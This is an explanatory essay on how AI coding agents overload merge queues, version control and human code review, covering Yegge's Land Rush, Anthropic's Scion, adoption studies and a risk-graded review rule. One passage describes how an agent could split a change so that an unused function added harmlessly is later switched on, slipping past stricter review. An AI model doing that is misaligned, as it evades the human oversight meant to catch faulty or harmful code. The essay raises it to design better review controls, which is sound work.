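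In *The Shape of Things to Come*, the programmer Steve Yegge (2026) describes trying batching and giving it up after returning to full-time work on the online game Wyvern with the help of AI agents. About forty agents produce 175 to 250 commits a day, and a build takes half an hour. Yegge began with batches of ten, bisecting when a batch failed, but the queue grew to 166. Yegge now uses a method called the Land Rush, which puts 120 to 150 commits on the main branch at once and has a swarm of agents repair whatever breaks, with "no bisections, no sequencing, no blame".

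A merge queue can fall behind when too many batches fail. If each commit has a chance *e* of breaking the build, independently of the others, a batch of *b* commits passes with probability (1 − *e*)^*b*. A plausible value of *e* is 1.9%, the rate at which AI-assisted pull requests would have broken the main branch according to *State of Merge Queues* (Danjou, 2026), which covers more than 200,000 merges by 477 teams that use Mergify. The rate for other pull requests in the same repositories was 4.4%. This is consistent with the finding that agents' merges more often need a later fix, because code can pass every test and still be faulty.

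At a 4.4% failure rate, about 36% of batches of ten would fail, and finding one culprit among ten takes up to four more builds. A day with 250 commits could need 61 builds, but a project that runs one build at a time can complete only 48. At 1.9%, the same day would need about 42. A few percentage points in the failure rate can therefore determine whether a queue keeps up. For a Land Rush of 150 commits, even the lower rate gives a 94% chance that something breaks.

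In *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing*, Danjou accepts that testing one commit per build is impossible at this rate, but objects to giving up the search for the change that broke the build. While a change waits in the queue, it still belongs to an agent with a goal and a plan. After 150 changes land together, those agents have finished, and the agents doing repairs have to work out what the others were attempting. Danjou would rather have the queue return a failing change to the agent that wrote it, with the error attached, though no queue does this yet. The swarm's diagnosis is also a search for the responsible change, so Danjou thinks Yegge has not really avoided bisection.

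The objection is right about the work repairs take but overstates the loss. The 150 commits remain separate in Git, and if each has a clear message and a link to its session record, a new agent can read what the old one was trying to do. Someone still has to find the right commit, but with 31 builds running at once, a search could split the 150 commits into 32 groups and find a single culprit in two rounds, or one hour. An ordinary bisection would take eight rounds. The faster search would use about 35 builds instead of 8, though, and Yegge was short of builds.

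Danjou concedes that three agents can each write something reasonable that conflicts with the others' work, so that no single change is to blame. Danjou also concedes that a broken main branch does Yegge very little harm, because nobody else works on the game. If there were a second team, it couldn't rely on the main branch while it was broken. The Land Rush is therefore a reasonable choice for one person with forty agents but a poor one for most companies.

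Trunk, another vendor, points out that a faulty merge queue can lose commits, so anything with write access to the main branch needs to meet a higher standard than other tools.

### Anthropic's replacement for Git

*Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an extreme case. Claude's ability to write code increased the number of changes the company merged from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to over 30,000 a day by September. The second figure may be closer to a peak than an average. Willison's (2026) description of Anthropic's chart, also titled *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, gives about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on 9 September.

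Nearly all of this work goes into one repository, whose main branch has almost 100 GB of history. The CI system makes about 25 million copies of the code a day. In five months, seven people built a version-control system called Scion and moved the repository to it from Git. They also built a review tool, Antique, whose change requests had almost fully replaced pull requests by mid-July.

TechSpot's *Anthropic ditched Git for its own version control system* (2026) sets out the main differences from Git:

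| | Git | Scion |
|---|---|---|
| Where commits, merges and history searches run | On each user's computer | On a server |
| What a commit stores | A pointer to a full listing of the repository's files | A list of the files that changed since its first parent |
| What a user or job downloads | Normally the whole repository | Chosen folders, or files as the job reads them |
| Work without a connection | Possible | Not supported |

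The work needed to make a commit in Scion is therefore proportional to the size of the change, not the size of the repository. In *An outsider's perspective on Scion and Mononoke*, typesanitizer, a source-control engineer at Databricks, writes that Anthropic copied this way of storing commits from Mononoke, Meta's open-source server, and gave credit only in a later update to its post.

According to TechSpot, Anthropic found that it could not use a merge queue that locks the whole repository, because hundreds or thousands of changes can merge while one set of tests is running. It now relies more on tests that run after merging and before deployment. When conflicts occur, Claude usually fixes them quickly. As in the Land Rush, faults can reach the main branch, but the tests can still catch them before they reach users.

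Few other teams need to copy this. *An AI lab's code merges jumped from 2,500 a day last spring* (Rojas, 2026) notes that Anthropic recommends Scion only for enormous shared repositories, and that the bottleneck has since moved to builds and tests. Most teams will encounter the growth in agents' work through GitHub. *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026) reports that GitHub recorded 7.38 billion commits in September 2026 and is rebuilding its Git infrastructure. Squash merging does little to reduce the load on GitHub, because agents still push their checkpoints there before anyone squashes them.

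## Review capacity and whether a person must approve every change

If a person has to approve every change, a company can merge only as much as the people who know its code have time to review. The company can rent more machines to speed up its merge queue, but finding more people who know its code is much harder. Agents have pushed many teams to the limit of their review time, and some companies now ask whether a person needs to approve every change.

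### How a review backlog grows

Suppose a company has ten reviewers with seven hours a week each for reviewing, and a change takes half an hour. Together they can clear

10 × 7 / 0.5 = 140 changes a week

If 160 changes arrive each week, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After 12 weeks, 240 changes are waiting, and a new one waits about 12 days. To keep up, reviewers would each have to spend an eighth hour on review or cut the average review to about 26 minutes.

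Reviewing corrected changes also uses up capacity. If each review has a chance *r* of ending in a request for corrections, and each repeat review takes as long as the first, a change needs 1/(1 − *r*) reviews on average. With *r* = 0.2 that is 1.25 reviews, so the same team can finish only 112 changes a week. Worse code therefore lengthens the queue even if the number of changes stays the same.

Delays also build up before a team reaches its limit, because changes arrive unevenly. A standard approximation from queueing theory treats the team as one fast reviewer and gives the average time to approval as 1/(*μ* − *λ*) weeks, where *μ* is the number of changes the team can clear in a week and *λ* is the number that arrive. If the team can clear 140 changes in a 40-hour week and 112 arrive, approval takes about an hour and a half on average. With 133 arrivals it takes nearly six hours, and with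 139 it takes the whole week. A team that was keeping up can therefore fall behind after a fairly small increase in agents' work.

### What happened at firms that adopted agents

The largest study of this problem, Chen and Stratton's *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (2026), compares firms before and after they adopted AI coding tools. Its data come from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams. The 14 November version covers 445 million work events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. These figures and the results below come from Woodruff's summary, *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

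The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose one firm adopts agents in March and goes from 100 pull requests a week to 150, while similar firms without agents go from 100 to 110. The estimated effect is the first increase minus the second:

(150 − 100) − (110 − 100) = 40

Firms adopted the tools at different times, so a firm that adopted them in September can serve as a comparison until then for one that adopted them in March.

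| Measure | Change after a firm adopted agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Resolved issues in Jira, a program for tracking tasks | +13.7% |

The increase in resolved issues, the measure of finished work, is borderline statistically significant. The earlier AI assistants, which suggest code while a person types, had an effect close to zero on finished work. The August version of the paper also found that a larger share of changes needed revision once firms had agents.

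The review figures look less alarming when applied to the ten reviewers. If they were just keeping up with 140 changes a week, 35.7% more changes would mean 190 a week and 95 hours of reviewing. A 43.4% increase in review labour would give them about 100 hours. On these estimates, reviewing time per change rose by only about 6%, although the time from when a reviewer starts on a change to when they approve it rose by 58.5%. Most of that extra time is probably spent waiting, for example for the author to answer a comment.

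Woodruff had argued two days earlier that most teams approve a flood of code without reading it, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Reviews had become slower and had more comments, and bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. Woodruff now thinks pull requests rose 35.7% while finished work rose 13.7% because reviewers were catching bad code and sending it back.

That is one possible explanation. The gap would also appear if agents split the same work into more pull requests, or if people used agents for small improvements that nobody had filed as issues. Woodruff points out that bug report counts are a poor guide to outages, which the paper does not measure.

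The firms chose when to adopt, so this was not a controlled experiment. Chen and Stratton have to assume that adopters would otherwise have followed the same path as firms that adopted later or never. They argue that the timing often depends on how long security reviews, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast a firm is growing. But a new head of engineering might bring in agents and stricter reviews in the same month, and the estimated effect of the agents would then include the effect of the stricter reviews. Firms that pay for engineering analytics may also be better organised than most. Jellyfish checked the manuscript only for proprietary information, and the funding came from elsewhere.

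### From commits to releases

A second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found a much larger increase in code from individual developers, which similarly shrank by the time it reached finished software. The study followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and used Microsoft's records to see when each began using an AI tool. It matched each one with a developer who had been similarly active in the same calendar week a year earlier. Developers from the same week would have been a less reliable comparison, because many of them were probably using AI privately.

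The table shows the combined effect of all three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Output | Multiple of the level without AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

An effect of 180% on commits shrinks to 30% on releases. The multiples are higher than in Chen and Stratton's study partly because a firm that adopts a tool still has employees who don't use it.

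People often start using a tool when they are about to be busy, which would exaggerate its apparent effect. To guard against this, the researchers matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI. They also found that the effects grew around major model launches.

Their explanation is that code and human effort are poor substitutes for each other. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that output needs the two in fixed proportions. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, is

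*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *Y* is finished output, *C* is the amount of code, *H* is human effort at the later stages, and all three start at 1. The exponent −3 follows from the elasticity, as (0.25 − 1)/0.25. If *C* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, output rises by 24%. Unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. But if *H* also rises by a fifth, output is up by 47%. Once agents have made code plentiful, an extra hour of the later human work is worth far more than extra code.

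The study doesn't show how much of that later work is review. The largest drop after commits comes between pull requests and projects, and the number of projects someone works on depends on what they choose to do as well as how fast reviewers are. Releases also wait for product decisions, compliance and testing, which O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* lists among the real constraints. The same article reports a June 2026 talk by Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, who said that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as the team's bottlenecks.

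### What reviewers say

In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company, evidently Microsoft, where most of the researchers work. Not every respondent saw every question.

Of the 322 people asked, 71% said their reviewing had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed the shift because AI tools had already dealt with the minor faults. Others no longer had time to read code line by line.

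Keeping up with the volume had become harder for 56% of reviewers and easier for 22%. Reviewers also reported more changes that were too large, more pressure to review quickly, and more authors who could not explain their own code. But repeated mistakes and descriptions that left out necessary context had become less common.

People who had used AI to review changes reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who hadn't, probably because those with the longest queues were the most likely to try it. Yet 78% of users said it had improved the quality of their reviews, and 68% said it had made them faster. Reviewers can work faster and still fall behind. If AI cuts a review from 30 minutes to 25, the ten reviewers can clear 168 changes a week, which is still too few if 190 arrive. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of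 the reviewing.

The survey also asked which strategies had helped most, apart from using AI to review. Each person could choose two.

| Strategy | Chose it as one of the two most helpful |
|---|---|
| Expect authors to review their own change before submitting it | 27% |
| Tell reviewers what the author intended and why | 26% |
| Write down knowledge about the code that people carry in their heads | 19% |
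| Have management encourage or reward reviewing | 16% |
| Require a change to be ready, with a passing build, before asking for review | 15% |
| Block changes that are too large or complex | 11% |
| Assign more people or hours to review | 11% |

Most of these strategies either move work to the author or improve conditions for reviewers. Moving work to the author makes sense when an agent has just saved the author several hours. If ten minutes of self-review saves a reviewer four minutes, the company spends more time in total, but the ten reviewers get through their 160 changes. These are opinions about what helped, though. Newman and colleagues did not measure whether teams that used a strategy caught more faults or approved changes sooner.

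### The case for and against human approval

All these remedies assume that a person will keep approving each change, but some companies have dropped that assumption. Newman and colleagues report that StrongDM, which sells software for controlling access to company systems, instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans". They describe OpenAI as another company that has built software with little or no human involvement. By contrast, they also cite guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security advice, and Debian, a volunteer project that makes a version of Linux. Both sets of guidelines require human review of every pull request, for reasons of security and human responsibility.

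The two sides disagree about whether checks can replace a reviewer's judgement, who is responsible for a change that nobody has read, and whether a hurried approval protects anything.

In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) report that people who would drop human review argue that review agents can do the job, or that the coding agent can check its own work. This is plausible for some changes. If an agent rewrites a shop's sales report to run faster, a program can compare the old and new totals for every day of the past year, and a person reading the code would add little. The evidence on review agents is mixed, since they find many bugs that people miss but also accept many wrong patches.

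The discount codes are a harder case. Attempt A passed every check because none of them included the fact that the shop's day ends at midnight in Chicago. A test for that fact, written before the agent started, would have made a reviewer unnecessary. Attempt B has such a test, but the programmer thought of it only after reading attempt A. Tests can replace a reviewer only for problems somebody has foreseen, and no ordinary test would have detected that the shop had two functions for the same job.

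A company can make someone, such as the programmer who started the agent, responsible for a change without having them read it, just as a restaurant owner answers for meals cooked by the staff. This settles who apologises and pays, but it works less well for repairs, because the person responsible may not know how the code works. In the Microsoft survey, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. One interviewee complained that reviewers now had more of the responsibility and authors had none.

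Reading changes is also how many people learn what is in the code. One interviewee who had built a review agent was reluctant for this reason to let it run alone. In Chen and Stratton's data, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. A company that stops reviewing may save time for a year and then find that it has few people left who could review a dangerous change. How quickly this happens is unknown. In the survey, 43% of reviewers agreed that review had become less useful for keeping up their understanding of the code, and 38% disagreed.

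**Hurried approval.** Requiring a person to approve every change does not give reviewers more time. If 420 changes arrive each week and the ten reviewers have to approve them all, each change gets ten minutes. One of the Microsoft interviewees said, "People are in a rush—they want an approval, they don't want a review."

It is hard to establish whether reviewers in general are becoming more careless. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 repositories and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived. But the same thing happened in repositories without agents, so agents may not be the cause. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that the share of agents' merged pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the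 usual level for human work. They contrast this with a study by Yu and colleagues, in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. It may be that more changes now get reviewed, but less thoroughly on average.

A quick approval still has some value. It stops an agent from merging by itself, and a reviewer may notice in ten seconds that a change to the help page has also edited the payment code. But everyone else may wrongly assume that somebody has read the change properly.

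Suppose that a full half-hour review catches 60% of serious faults and a ten-minute one catches 20%. The ten reviewers can look at all 420 changes for ten minutes each, or read the riskiest 140 properly and let the rest through on automated checks. The first plan catches 20% of the serious faults. The second catches 60% of whatever share *s* is in the riskiest third, so it is better if

0.6*s* > 0.2

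which means that *s* is more than a third. If the company can sort changes well enough to put 70% of the serious faults in that group, the second plan catches 42%, about twice as many. But if ten minutes is enough to catch 35% of faults, *s* has to be above 58%, and a company that is bad at judging risk would do better to skim everything.

The pressure to approve faster is likely to increase. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its present pace, and by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. Woodruff expects managers to notice the difference, and warns that approval time falls whether reviewers understand changes faster or stop reading them. A company that sets a target for approval time should also track how many merged changes later need a fix.

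### Grading review by risk

A company can require human approval only for changes where a mistake would do serious harm or be hard to undo. Many reviewers already do something similar informally. In the Microsoft survey, 36% said they assess a change's risk to decide how much attention to give it.

Reviewers used to judge a change's risk partly by its author, and read a careful colleague's work less closely. That no longer works well when they can't tell how much of the change the colleague wrote or read. One interviewee said every pull request now needed the scrutiny they would give an intern's. Judging risk by which parts of the system a change affects is safer.

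A review is worth its time if

*b* × *k* × *L* > *t*

where *b* is the chance that a change is faulty although it passed the checks, *k* is the chance that the reviewer notices, *L* is the number of hours the fault would cost, and *t* is the length of the review in hours. For the easiest kind of task in the earlier example of automated checks, *b* was 0.17. If a half-hour review catches half of such faults, it pays for itself when a fault would cost more than about six hours. If a new sentence on a help page has a 2% chance of being wrong and would take half an hour to put right, a review saves 18 seconds on average, and even a five-minute review is a waste.

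Reversibility matters because it changes *L*. One revert removes a bad sentence, but a migration that deletes customers' addresses might take weeks to repair, and a leaked password can't be made secret again.

Nobody can estimate these numbers for every change, so the shop needs a rule that is quick to apply. It might ask these questions in order:

1. Does the change affect prices, discounts, payments, customers' details, permissions, the structure of the database, existing tests or the CI settings? If so, a person who knows that part of the code must approve it.
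2. Would reverting the commit leave any harm behind, such as deleted data, sent emails or lost sales? If so, a person must approve it.
3. Could it go wrong without setting off an alarm? If so, a person must approve it.
4. If all three answers are no, the change can merge when the automated checks pass, and someone reads one in ten of these changes afterwards.

The discount-code change needs a person's approval under the first question, and would need it even if the shop had left discounts off the list. Reverting attempt A would restore the old checkout program, but not the sales lost when customers gave up after the shop refused their codes. A program that refuses a code six hours early is working as its tests require, so no alarm would go off and the shop would probably learn of the problem from a customer's complaint.

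Size would have been a bad test of whether a change needed a person's approval. Attempt A was short, added a column without deleting anything, and could be reverted with one command, so a rule for small changes might have exempted it.

The parts of the change also carry different risks:

| Part | Possible harm | What a revert leaves behind | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script that adds the column | It fails or slows the shop during the release | A harmless extra column | Someone who knows the database |
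| Checkout rule | It refuses valid codes or accepts expired ones | Lost sales, or discounts the shop didn't mean to give | Someone who knows the checkout program |
| New tests | They expect the wrong expiry time and hide a fault | Nothing | The same person, who works out the right time independently |
| Help text for staff, if in a separate pull request | Confusing wording | Nothing | Automated checks, with occasional sampling |

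If changes with different review requirements are in one pull request, the strictest requirement applies to all of it. Moving a simple change, such as an edit to help text, into its own pull request saves a reviewer's time, but splitting work this way can also bypass the stricter requirement. For example, an agent could add an unused function in one harmless-looking change and switch it on in another. The review requirement should therefore depend on what the code will do once the whole task is finished.

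The agent should not rate the risk of its own change either, since an agent that has misunderstood the task will probably misjudge the risk too. The shop can sort most changes by the files they touch. GitHub lets a team name the owners of particular files and require their approval for any change to them. The shop could apply this rule to the checkout folder, the migrations and the file that lists the owners. The rule would miss changes elsewhere that affect checkout indirectly, such as an edit to the shared date function, so the shop should require approval for changes to shared code too.

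A rule like this could end the ten reviewers' backlog. If 40 of the 160 weekly changes are low-risk and people read four of those afterwards, 124 reviews remain, which take 62 of the 70 hours.

Sampling can show whether the low-risk group really is low-risk, but only slowly. If people read *n* randomly chosen changes and find no serious faults, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below roughly 3/*n*. After 50 clean reviews, which would take about three months at four a week, up to 6% of the exempt changes could still be seriously faulty. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 clean reviews. The shop should start with a narrow exemption and widen it as the results come in.

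The rule also has to define who counts as a reviewer. In the public projects that Agarwal, Miller and colleagues studied, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests. Agents' work got more independent review than people's work if that developer counted as an independent reviewer, but less if they counted as the author. For the discount codes, the programmer who wrote the task description could approve the help text without a second reviewer. But they had already missed the time zone in the plan, so a second reviewer for the checkout rule would be worth the extra half-hour.

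A graded rule suits a team that runs its own agents and knows what they can access, but it suits Debian less well. An open-source project takes code from strangers, some of whom may want to add something harmful, and an attacker who can read the rule will write a change that looks low-risk. Debian's software also runs on other people's computers, where the project can't revert changes itself. Requiring a person to approve every change is therefore easier to justify for Debian, even though it makes the review queue longer.
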